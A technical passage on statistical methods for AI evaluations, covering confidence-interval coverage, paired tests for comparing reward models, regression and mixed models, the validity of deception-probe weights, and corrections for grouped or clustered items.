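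The binomial formula gives the location-adjusted interval's exact coverage at each of Arawjo's pass rates. This coverage averages 96.7% over the twelve rates with 15 items and 95.0% with 100. The same calculation for the Wilson interval gives 95.6% and 94.7%, consistent with the simulated figures.

With 15 items, the adjusted and Wilson intervals have exactly the same coverage at ten of the twelve pass rates. The adjusted interval's lead comes entirely from the other two, 30% and 70%, so a slightly different list of rates could have produced a tie. At a true accuracy of 70%, the Wilson intervals for one error and for eight errors narrowly miss the true value, while the adjusted intervals narrowly include it, so coverage is 91.5% for Wilson and 98.0% for the adjusted interval.

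### Average coverage and the worst case

Even the good intervals do poorly at some combinations of accuracy and sample size, which these averages don't show. Agresti and Coull found that with 100 items, the Wilson interval's coverage falls to 83.8% at a true accuracy of about 99.8%. At that accuracy, the interval for one error ends just below the true value, so the Wilson interval contains the true value only when there are no errors. With a larger test set, the dip moves closer to 100% accuracy, but the lowest coverage stays at about 84%.

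The adjusted interval has the same weakness. With 100 items, its coverage falls to 83.3% at a true accuracy just above 99.82%. Like any interval built on the half-count estimate, it also excludes the highest accuracies, in this case those above 99.997%.

Some AI evaluation papers overlook these dips. Franzone and colleagues justify the Wilson interval by saying it has correct coverage for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. Its average coverage is good in those cases, but that is also where its worst dips occur. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents that operate computers, states that the interval has close to its nominal coverage with as few as three attempts at a task. The 95% interval for one success in three attempts starts at 6.1%. If an agent's true success rate is just below that, the interval contains it only when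 all three attempts fail, which happens 83% of the time.

Whether this matters depends on what a confidence level should guarantee. Agresti and Coull argue that most practitioners care about how often a method is right over many problems, so average coverage is the relevant measure. With 100 items, the Wilson interval's coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of possible accuracies. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, object that an interval whose coverage is sometimes below its stated level doesn't meet the definition of a confidence interval. They accept that the Clopper–Pearson interval, which does meet that definition, is longer on average, and ask how poor coverage must be before a method no longer qualifies.

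The argument from averages is weaker in AI safety than in general statistics. It depends on users measuring accuracies across the whole range, but a team that builds monitors may work with false positive rates below 1% for years. If coverage dips at those rates, the team gets poor coverage every time. When the interval misses in the dip near 100%, it lies wholly below the true accuracy, so the team would err on the side of caution by underestimating its monitor.

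Coverage also dips at more ordinary accuracies, but by less. In Anglin's simulations, with true values from 50% to 95% and 10 to 250 texts, coverage of the Wilson interval fell as low as 89%, while that of the Agresti–Coull interval never fell below 92.5%. Coverage of the uniform-prior interval drops further, to 81.7% with ten items and a true accuracy of 98%, because its interval for a single error stops at 97.7%. The Wilson and adjusted intervals for a single error both include 98%, so their coverage is 98.4%.

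A researcher who needs guaranteed coverage should use the Clopper–Pearson interval. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%. It was about 10% longer than the Wilson interval on average, but the extra length seems reasonable when an evaluation supports a claim about safety.

### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Until recently, the Wald interval on the accuracy scale was the standard recommendation for language-model evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advised researchers to compute standard errors from the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. Few evaluation papers reported error bars at the time, so a simple formula improved on common practice. Miller also had a good reason to prefer a general method, since the formula works for fractional scores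 as well as right-or-wrong ones and extends to related questions and paired comparisons between models. The Wilson interval, in its usual form, handles only a count of successes.

Miller's advice is for evaluations with "a large number of questions", but Miller doesn't say how many that is. One of the examples is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same kind of standard error to HumanEval and gets about four percentage points for a model with 50% accuracy.

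Bowyer and colleagues replied that researchers shouldn't use the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. They accepted that it works well with thousands, but noted that better methods for a single accuracy are just as easy to use.

HumanEval is close to their boundary, but here too the number of errors matters more than the number of items. If a model solves 137 of the 164 problems, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. The endpoints differ by less than a percentage point, so Miller's formula is good enough. If a stronger model solves 162, the Wald interval is 97.1% to 100.5% and the Wilson interval is 95.7% to 99.7%. The highest plausible error rate is then 2.9% with the Wald interval and 4.3% with the Wilson interval.

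Bowyer and colleagues have a stronger case than Miller when the result is a single accuracy figure from items scored right or wrong. The Wilson interval takes no extra work and is at least as good with large samples, so there is no need to determine when the Wald interval becomes acceptable. Miller's preference for a general formula is easier to justify when scores are fractional or items are related, because those cases have no equally simple replacement.

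### Software

The Wilson interval is also the easiest to obtain. Bowyer and colleagues give a short Python example that uses SciPy, a standard scientific library, to compute the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals from the numbers of successes and items. The uniform-prior interval takes two more lines. Arawjo's package, *evalstats*, reads a spreadsheet of results and automatically uses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes another Python library that offers the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and checks its results against those of an established statistics package.

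The location-adjusted interval takes more work. With the R package *waldi*, a user with a single accuracy would have to fit a logistic regression with only an intercept, request an interval for that intercept and convert the limits back to accuracies. Users install the package from its public code repository, which Kosmidis last updated in March 2019, according to an index of open-source software that checked it in June 2025. The closed-form limits are short enough to program by hand in any language, but users who do this will have to test their code.

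## Regression models for comparing systems and testing probe weights

The Wilson interval makes the location adjustment largely unnecessary for a single accuracy, but regression models have no equally simple substitute. A regression that compares two systems may need a separate nuisance parameter for the difficulty of each topic, all estimated from the same small data set. Errors in these estimates can distort the test of the coefficient that measures the difference between the systems. The location adjustment is more useful here than for a single accuracy. It helps when there are 18 nuisance parameters, helps less when every item has its own, and doesn't apply to a probe with more weights than training examples.

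### Eighteen days of crying babies

Di Caterina and Kosmidis reanalyse an experiment on whether lulling stops babies from crying. On each of 18 days, the experimenters lulled one baby and observed several others as controls, 143 babies in all. Babies may cry more on some days than on others, so the model has an intercept for each day:

log-odds that baby j is quiet on day i = β_i + γ·z_ij

where z_ij is 1 for the lulled baby and 0 for the controls. The coefficient γ is the log odds ratio for lulling, and the 18 day effects are nuisance parameters.

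A well-established remedy for this model is the conditional likelihood, the probability of the data given the total number of quiet babies on each day. The day effects cancel out of it, so it is a useful benchmark for the adjusted statistics.

| Method | Estimate of γ | Statistic for γ = 0 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wald | 1.43 | 1.951 | 0.051 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.43 | 2.160 | 0.031 |
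| Wald, bias-reduced estimate | 1.16 | 1.736 | 0.083 |
| Location-adjusted, ordinary estimate | 1.43 | 1.926 | 0.054 |
| Location-adjusted, bias-reduced estimate | 1.16 | 1.906 | 0.057 |
| Conditional Wald | 1.26 | 1.831 | 0.067 |
| Conditional likelihood ratio | 1.26 | 2.021 | 0.043 |

The ordinary estimate is 14% larger than the conditional estimate, and the bias-reduced estimate is 8% smaller. The location adjustment reduces the difference between the Wald statistics for the ordinary and bias-reduced estimates from 0.21 to 0.02, and both adjusted p-values lie between the two conditional p-values. But the adjustment lowers the ordinary statistic by only about 1%, so this data set alone would be weak evidence for using it.

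The stronger evidence comes from a simulation. Di Caterina and Kosmidis generated 50,000 data sets in which lulling had no effect and the day effects equalled their estimates from the real data. An accurate test should then give uniformly distributed p-values, with 5% below 0.05 and 10% below 0.10. The p-values from the ordinary Wald and likelihood ratio tests were far from uniform. A parametric bootstrap with 1,000 samples did no better than these tests, although it takes much more computation. Both location-adjusted statistics gave p-values close to uniform, especially the one built on the bias-reduced estimate, and so did the conditional likelihood ratio test. The paper shows these results as histograms, so it is hard to tell how many percentage points of error the adjustment removes at the 5% level. The simulation also covers only one set of day effects.

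### The same model for two reward models

Suppose two reward models judge preference pairs from 18 topics. The intercept β_i now describes how easy topic i is, z_ij records which reward model made the judgement, and γ is the log odds ratio between the two models. The regression has the same form as the one for the babies. This is only an analogy, and there appears to be no published test of the location-adjusted statistic on AI evaluation data.

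The analogy is also imperfect because each baby was either lulled or not, whereas an evaluator normally gives both reward models the same preference pairs. A pair that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, even within a topic. A regression with only topic intercepts treats the two results as independent, so it usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference. The amount of data per intercept differs too. The experiment had about eight babies per day, but some categories in Franzone and colleagues' legal test set contain only two or four pairs.

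An intercept for each preference pair would account for the shared difficulty. Unfortunately, it leaves only two observations per intercept.

### One intercept for every item

Take an invented test in which reward models A and B judge the same 100 pairs.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 10 |

System A's accuracy is 85% and system B's is 75%. In the regression model, the log-odds of a correct answer on item i are β_i for B and β_i + γ for A.

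If both models get an item right, maximum likelihood sends its intercept to infinity, which fits the item perfectly whatever the value of γ. The same happens in the other direction if both get it wrong. Only the 20 disagreements affect the estimate. For each of these, the best-fitting intercept is −γ/2, which gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−γ/2)) of being right and B the complementary probability. Write b for the number of items that only A gets right and c for the number that only B gets right. The likelihood is highest when A's fitted probability equals b/(b + c), so

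γ̂ = 2·log(b/c)

But under the model, the probability that only A gets an item right is exp(γ) times the probability that only B does. With many items, b/c therefore approaches exp(γ), and the estimate approaches 2γ. In the example, maximum likelihood gives an odds ratio of 9, although the disagreements split 3 to 1. More items don't remove this bias, because each one adds another intercept. Statisticians call this the incidental parameter problem.

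The tests also reject too often, because the ordinary Wald statistic is √2 times as large as the conditional one (3.01 instead of 2.13 in the example) and the signed root of the likelihood ratio statistic is too large by the same factor. If the two systems are equally good, a nominal 5% test gives a significant result about 17% of the time, regardless of the number of items.

With many items and no true difference, the location adjustment multiplies this model's Wald statistic by ¾, which lowers the false positive rate from 17% to about 6.5%. That is a large improvement, given that the theory behind the adjustment assumes a fixed number of parameters. But the remaining error does not disappear as more items are added. Di Caterina and Kosmidis leave the theory for data divided into many groups to future research.

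Bias reduction has a better reputation in such problems. According to Kosmidis and Firth, a 2018 paper by Lunardon showed that it is particularly effective for a few parameters of interest among many nuisance parameters. With only two outcomes per item, though, it can badly overcorrect. If the systems disagree on a share d of the items and the true γ is small, Firth's estimate approaches

γ · 36d/(7 + 20d)

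as the number of items grows.

| Items on which the systems disagree | Firth's estimate as a multiple of the true γ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 |
| 44% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.40 |

Firth's penalty makes the infinite intercepts finite. The items on which the systems agree then count as evidence that the systems are alike, so the estimate shrinks too much when there are many such items. In the 100-item example, Firth's method gives an odds ratio of just under 2. The location-adjusted test uses this estimate, so it is affected too. With 20% disagreement and many items, it would find a nonexistent difference only about 1.5% of the time, and would therefore also miss many real ones.

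### Keeping only the disagreements

Conditioning solves the problem exactly. If exactly one of the two systems is right on an item, the probability that it is A is

exp(γ) / (1 + exp(γ))

The item's intercept cancels, which reduces the comparison to a single proportion, b out of b + c, whose log-odds is γ. McNemar's test checks whether this proportion could be 50%. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about individual characters, uses the test to compare pairs of models and to compare the same model with and without extended thinking.

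The methods for a single accuracy therefore apply, with 20 disagreements in place of 100 items. The half-count estimate of γ is log(15.5/5.5) = 1.04, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.8. The location-adjusted 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.1 to 8.0. Bias reduction works well here because the analyst applies it after removing the nuisance parameters.

The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.041 for a 15–5 split. The mid-p version gives 0.027, because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. This makes it less conservative, but its false positive rate sometimes exceeds the stated level.

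Most evaluators would rather report the difference in accuracy, which is 10 percentage points in the example, than an odds ratio. The Bonett–Price interval is a simple choice. It adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of items, then applies a Wald formula for paired data:

p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2), p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96·√[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/(n + 2)]

For the 100 pairs, this gives a difference of 1.0 to 18.6 points. The Wald formula for two independent samples, which doesn't account for the pairing, gives −1.0 to 21.0 points and so can't rule out a tie.

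### How the paired methods perform

Arawjo tested these tools on simulated evaluations of up to 100 items. The simulations include some extremely lopsided comparisons, such as one in which B is right and A is wrong on 52% of the items, and A is never right when B is wrong.

| 95% interval for the difference | Mean coverage | Worst coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 points |
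| Bayesian paired method | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 points |
| May–Johnson, with a minimum width | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21.4 points |
| Wald for independent samples | 91.7% | 15.0% | 28.3 points |
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 points |

Bowyer and colleagues proposed the Bayesian paired method for small evaluations. Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because it has a better worst case and runs much faster, and rejects the shorter May–Johnson interval because its coverage can fall to 80%. Each scenario's coverage figure comes from only 300 simulated data sets. Even an interval with exactly 95% coverage would have an estimated coverage as low as 91% or 92% somewhere among hundreds of scenarios, so the gap between 91.7% and 89.0% is not strong evidence. The failures of the bootstrap and the unpaired Wald interval are far too large to be noise.

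The results for p-values show a clearer problem with the Bayesian method.

| Test at the 5% level | Mean false positive rate | Rate with 100 items | Worst rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, exact | 1.0% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 28.4% |
| McNemar, mid-p | 1.9% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 33.2% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 35.4% |
| Bayesian test for binary pairs | 4.2% | 9.4% | 19.3% | 37.4% |

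The Bayesian test's false positive rate rises from 2.1% with 20 items to 9.4% with 100, although a user would expect it to fall with more data. In samples from real benchmark results, the rate reached 7.5% with 100 items, compared with 4.7% for the mid-p test. Arawjo recommends the mid-p test even though the Wilcoxon test has slightly more power, partly because the Wilcoxon test contradicts the Bonett–Price interval about three times as often.

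Arawjo didn't test the location-adjusted statistic, but it probably adds little to a plain comparison of two systems, since the paired data reduce to a single count. It is more likely to help when a regression contains a moderate number of other terms, such as topic, response length and response order. Conditional likelihood can still remove the topic intercepts from a logistic regression, but it requires specialised software and doesn't work for other models, such as probit regression. The location adjustment works for both logistic and probit regression and needs only one fit.

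### Treating difficulty as random

Evaluators who compare many systems more often use a mixed model. It assumes that the item intercepts come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates that distribution's variance, so one nuisance parameter replaces the hundreds needed to give each item its own intercept.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because another draw of questions might have been easier or harder. Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy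 but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower because the mixed models combine information across systems and questions. The mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were the most difficult for these systems. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes the question writers' difficulty labels as only weakly related to the systems' results.

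The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. In its summary, NIST claims the advantage only for models that are "well specified", and the distribution of item difficulties is hard to check with a few dozen items. Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues themselves consider very small benchmarks poorly suited to any frequentist method. For benchmarks of AI agents, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse, and ordinary mixed models only when most systems have attempted most tasks. Its Bayesian analysis couldn't rule out that the systems on several agent benchmarks had no true differences.

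Researchers often combine mixed models with the ordinary Wald method. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits a random intercept for each prompt and reports odds ratios with 95% Wald intervals. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on questions about research papers. Its regression has a coefficient for each language model, an effect for each question and a random intercept for each paper. It finds no strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models differ from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and keeps the hypothesis of no difference. This conclusion depends heavily on the standard errors, because an interval that is too wide can hide a real difference.

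These Wald intervals seem well suited to the location adjustment. The general formula covers any model for which the analyst can compute the variance of the estimates and approximate their bias, and Di Caterina and Kosmidis allow the bias to be estimated by simulation. However, the likelihood of a logistic mixed model is an integral with no closed form, so the algebra for ordinary logistic regression doesn't apply. An evaluator would have to build the adjustment and check the coverage of the adjusted intervals by simulation.

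### More weights than examples

A probe is also a logistic regression, but we can't calculate p-values for its weights in the same way with probe data sets of the usual size. If we could, a small p-value might seem to show that the language model represents deception in a particular activation.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 54 texts, as many as in one of Bajwa and Poesio's deception sets, using 4,096 activations for each. If the 54 lists of activations are linearly independent, the researcher can find weights that give each text any desired score, such as +1 for every deceptive text and −1 for every honest one. The data are therefore separated, and the maximum likelihood estimates are infinite. The same would be true if the researcher had assigned the labels by flipping a coin, so perfect accuracy on the training texts is no evidence that the probe detects deception.

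Firth's method doesn't make the test valid here, because its guarantee of finite estimates requires a design matrix with full column rank, which is impossible with 4,096 columns and only 54 rows. The determinant in the penalty is zero for every set of weights, so its logarithm is minus infinity everywhere and no set of weights has a higher penalised likelihood than any other. The researcher could change the weights in at least 4,042 independent directions without changing the score of any training text. The data therefore contain no information about most individual weights, and adjusting the test statistic can't add any.

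Probe software still returns weights because it usually adds a penalty on large ones, which determines which of the many equally well-fitting solutions it returns. A weight's size then depends partly on the penalty and on how the researcher scaled the activations, so dividing the weight by a standard error doesn't give a meaningful Wald test.

### Many weights, but fewer than examples

Larger training sets can avoid this extreme case. With 2,000 texts and 400 activations, for instance, the full-rank condition normally holds. But the standard corrections still become unreliable, because they assume that the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of observations grows.

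Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, study the case in which the number of covariates is a fixed fraction of the number of observations. Earlier work by Candès and Sur had found that, for normally distributed covariates, a sharp boundary separates cases where the maximum likelihood estimates are almost certainly all finite from cases where at least one is almost certainly infinite. The boundary depends on the ratio of covariates to observations and on how strongly the covariates predict the outcome. More predictive activations reach the boundary at a lower ratio, so successful probes are the most likely to have infinite estimates.

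Even where maximum likelihood gives finite weights, they are too large on average, and collecting more data at the same ratio doesn't fix this. Sur and Candès derived a factor for rescaling them, but it exists only on that side of the boundary. Firth's method gives finite estimates on both sides. In simulations with 2,000 observations, Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz found that Firth's method almost eliminated the average error on the side where maximum likelihood estimates are finite, giving weights about 1.02 times the true ones. On the other side, it shrank the weights too much.

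They propose a simple formula for the amount of shrinkage. Let κ be the ratio of covariates to observations, s₀ the standard deviation of the part of the log-odds that comes from the covariates, and s the square root of s₀² plus the squared intercept. When maximum likelihood fails, Firth's weights are on average about

κ^(−1.17) · s^(−1.87) · s₀^(0.82)

times the true weights. With half as many covariates as observations, no intercept and s₀ = 5, the factor is about 0.41, so the analyst would divide every weight by 0.41. The formula explained more than 99% of the variation in their main experiment, though it became less accurate when the intercept was large relative to the other effects. It is a conjecture based on simulations, and it assumes normally distributed covariates, which activations need not be.

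A more basic limitation is that the formula corrects only the average error over all the weights. A particular weight can still be far too large or far too small, and the formula provides no standard error for it. Using the formula also requires an estimate of s₀, which is hard to get when the training data are separated.

One way to avoid these problems is to reduce the number of covariates before fitting. A researcher could summarise the activations with five principal components, chosen without looking at the labels, and fit a regression to those. The full-rank condition then holds, and the location-adjusted statistic can test each component. But each test then concerns a combination of activations, which may be harder to interpret than a single activation.

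Another approach is to fit a small regression for each activation separately. Di Caterina and Kosmidis did something similar with brain scans from 50 patients with multiple sclerosis. At each location in the brain, they used a probit regression with seven coefficients to relate the presence of damage to characteristics such as age and disease duration. Among the patterns of damage that varied between patients, the maximum likelihood estimate was infinite in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the characteristic. The likelihood ratio calculation for disease duration failed in 18%. The bias-reduced estimates were always finite, so the location-adjusted statistic could be computed at every location.

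With the adjustment, the statistic for disease duration exceeded 1 in absolute value at 24.8% of locations, up from 18.9%. Di Caterina and Kosmidis describe this as stronger signal detection, but nobody knows which of those locations are related to disease duration, so some of the extra signals could be false. A researcher who tested thousands of activations this way would also need to correct for the number of tests. Each test would show whether one activation, taken alone, is related to the label, which can differ from that activation's role in a probe that uses all of them together.

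### Confidence in a weight and in an accuracy

A researcher can still put a good error bar on a probe's accuracy. A trained probe is a fixed rule for classifying texts. If the test texts are independent and were not used to train or choose the probe, the number it classifies correctly follows a binomial distribution, whether it has five weights or 4,096. The Wilson interval therefore works as well for a probe as for a reward model, and a researcher can compare two probes on the same texts with McNemar's test. The interval applies only to the probe that was tested. Training on a different sample of 54 texts could produce a better or worse probe, and only repeating the training would show how much accuracy varies between training samples.

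High accuracy on new texts is also little evidence about individual weights. If two activations have the same scale and always rise and fall together, the probe's scores depend only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 2 and 0 give the same accuracy as weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and −8. The researcher could be nearly certain that the probe detects deception in 95% of new cases and still not know which of the two activations the language model uses.

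## Items that share prompts, sources or repeated runs

The Wilson interval and the location-adjusted interval both assume that graded items are independent. Many evaluation sets break this assumption because their items come in groups. If items in the same group tend to be right or wrong together, another item from that group adds less information than one from a new group, and intervals that assume independence are too narrow. This error is often far larger than the one the location adjustment corrects.

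### The cost of grouped items

A reward-model test often has several response pairs per prompt, and a prompt on an obscure subject can make all its pairs hard. Items for testing a probe may come from one template filled with different names, or from one long transcript cut into passages. If a template's wording is misleading, the probe may get every version wrong. Repeated runs of one item have even more in common, since they differ only in the randomness of the model's output.

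Suppose n items come in groups of m. Each item has probability p of being right, two items in the same group have correlation ρ, and different groups are independent. The variance of the number right in one group is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p) = m·p(1 − p)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding this up over the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed accuracy:

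Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second bracket is the variance inflation, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. If each group has its own accuracy and its items are otherwise independent, ρ is the variance of those accuracies divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 when all groups are equally hard and 1 when the answers within each group are all right or all wrong.

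If 300 response pairs come from 60 prompts, five per prompt, with ρ = 0.3, the variance is inflated by a factor of 1 + 4 · 0.3 = 2.2. The effective sample size is then about 136, and the interval should be 48% wider. An interval that ignores the grouping would have coverage of about 81% instead of 95%. At 90% accuracy, the location adjustment narrows the same interval by about 0.5%.

Adding more pairs to the same prompts doesn't help much, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, which is 200 in this example. Unequal groups give a smaller effective sample size than equal ones. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) uses an inflation factor that weights each group by its size. If 40 of the 60 prompts had two pairs each and the other 20 had eleven, the factor would be 3.28 and the effective sample size of the 300 pairs would be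 only 91.

The correlation between items in the same group varies widely across evaluations. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for grouping, using results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the grouped standard error was 1.88 times as large as the ordinary one. That implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 items gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On two reading tests, the ratio was 1.10 for RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, and 3.05 for DROP, which has about 16.

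### A standard error computed from groups

A researcher doesn't need to know ρ to allow for it. For each group g, let R_g be the number of right answers minus the number expected at the overall accuracy, m_g·p̂. Apart from a negligible term, Miller's cluster-robust standard error is

SE = (1/n) · √(ΣR_g²)

If the items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up and R_g is large. If the items are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel. The formula allows any pattern of correlation within groups but requires the groups to be independent of each other.

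With few groups, this standard error is too small on average because it uses deviations from p̂, which is calculated from the same groups, instead of from the unknown true accuracy. With G groups of equal size, the expected squared standard error is 1 − 1/G times the true variance, so it is 20% too low with five groups. Multiplying the squared standard error by G/(G − 1) removes this bias. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe three standard corrections for regression models. For a single accuracy with equal groups, all three reduce to that factor, which Miller's formula omits. They differ when groups are unequal, and the jackknife version, which leaves out one group at a time, tends to perform best in simulations.

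Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, show that when two kinds of groups are compared, the relative bias depends on the number of groups of the rarer kind. A probe test with honest examples from 40 transcripts and deceptive ones from three would therefore have the problems of a three-group sample. Their correction reduces the bias from order 1/G to order 1/G², but it can produce a negative variance estimate when there are only two or four groups of one kind.

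Even after bias correction, a standard error from five groups is computed from only five numbers and can be far too small by chance. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) notes that the large-sample approximation can remain poor even with a corrected variance. The usual remedy for G groups is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding quantile of the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five groups, 2.26 for ten and 2.00 for 60.

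Anglin describes a way to put both ideas into the Wilson interval. The researcher computes an effective sample size from the cluster-robust standard error,

n_eff = [p̂(1 − p̂)/SE²] · (1.96/t)²

and uses it in place of n. For 270 right out of 300 in the earlier example, the ordinary Wilson interval is 86.1% to 92.9%. With an inflation of 2.2 and 60 prompts, n_eff is 131 and the interval becomes 83.7% to 94.1%. The method fails after a perfect score, because every R_g is zero and n_eff is zero divided by zero. An evaluator would then need a value of ρ from other data.

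Chandrahas's library uses a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Like the uncorrected formula, this bootstrap understates how much groups vary when there are few of them, because it can only reuse the groups in the sample.

### The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on artificial grouped data as well as on independent items. For each data set, they drew an overall accuracy θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and a concentration d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. They then drew each group's accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), and each item in the group was answered correctly with that probability. When d is small, accuracy varies widely between groups.

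The ordinary Wald interval and the version with Miller's clustered standard error both had coverage well below the stated level on small data sets. So did the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore the groups. Only a Bayesian method built on the same grouped model had coverage close to the stated level at all four sizes, from 3 to 100 items. It draws 10,000 candidate pairs of θ and d, weights each pair by how well it fits the number of correct answers in every group, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ.

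The clustered Wald interval performed poorly, which fits the theory. The Bayesian method's success is weaker evidence, because its assumptions matched the process that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing θ from other distributions and fixing it at 50%, 80% and 95%, though they kept the same distribution for d. Coverage stayed close to the stated level in these tests.

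That distribution implies very strong correlation within groups. In this model ρ equals 1/(d + 1), so its average is about 0.6, and only one data set in ten has a correlation below 0.3. Ten thousand draws of d will rarely include one that gives a correlation below 0.08. If items within a benchmark's groups are only weakly correlated, the Bayesian interval would probably be too wide unless the user changed the prior.

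Bowyer and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for such data, but *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* had already given a Wilson interval that uses an estimate of ρ. Their simulation didn't include this interval, so it doesn't show how the interval would have compared with the Bayesian method.

### How many sources an evaluation needs

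An evaluator with a fixed budget can often choose between many items from each of a few sources and a few items from each of many. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this choice using real results. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu had a small language model attempt each problem 64 times, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates, keeping the mix of difficulty levels fixed. Each set's score was the average success rate over 16 attempts per problem, and the score on the whole pool served as the true value.

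| 100 problems drawn as | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The interval computed as if problems were independent was 13 to 14 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74, so by the inflation formula 100 problems from ten templates provide as much information as about 13 independent ones.

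Qiu estimates ρ from data outside the evaluation and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten templates, the factor is 2.8. With ρ estimated from 15 other questions, coverage on the three concentrated designs rose to between 93% and 98%. The method works better than the bootstrap here because ten templates contain little information about how much templates differ.

The second experiment used public results from 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository were only weakly related, with a typical ρ of 0.037, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. When all 40 came from one repository, the ordinary interval's coverage was 83%. The bootstrap's coverage was 0%, because resampling a single repository always returns the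 same score. Widening the interval with a ρ taken from ten other systems brought coverage to 94% or 95%.

Earlier results can also help an evaluator plan. Qiu used them to predict how much the spread would grow if the same number of tasks came from fewer repositories. For designs with at least two repositories, results from ten systems predicted the typical growth for the others to within 3%, and results from three systems were nearly as accurate. The prediction had to account for the small number of eligible repositories. Different draws of eight from the ten eligible repositories contain mostly the same ones, so results vary less between draws than under the textbook formula, which assumes an unlimited supply.

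A borrowed ρ can be wrong for a particular system, since ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 among the SWE-bench systems. The GSM-Symbolic results come from one model, and the pilot for that model took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation. The correction also worked less well for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

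The choice of groups also matters. Qiu grouped MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. That ρ mattered only if the mix of subjects and difficulties changed between test sets. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage. For a probe test, the relevant groups are those that a repeat of the test would replace, such as transcripts or templates.

### Combining the location adjustment with a robust variance

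Di Caterina and Kosmidis say that their adjustment can use other variance formulas, including robust ones. As an example, they cite MacKinnon and White (1985), whose formula allows items to have different variances but still treats them as independent. A cluster-robust variance also allows items in the same group to be correlated. Di Caterina and Kosmidis's derivation seems to permit one when there are many groups, but two quantities that are simple for a binomial count then have to be estimated differently.

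The leading bias of the estimated log-odds is proportional to the variance of the observed accuracy, so grouping increases both by the same factor. In the example with 60 prompts, the bias is 2.2 times as large as the binomial formula implies. Adding half a success and half a failure so removes less than half of the bias, and adding 1.1 of each would remove the leading term.

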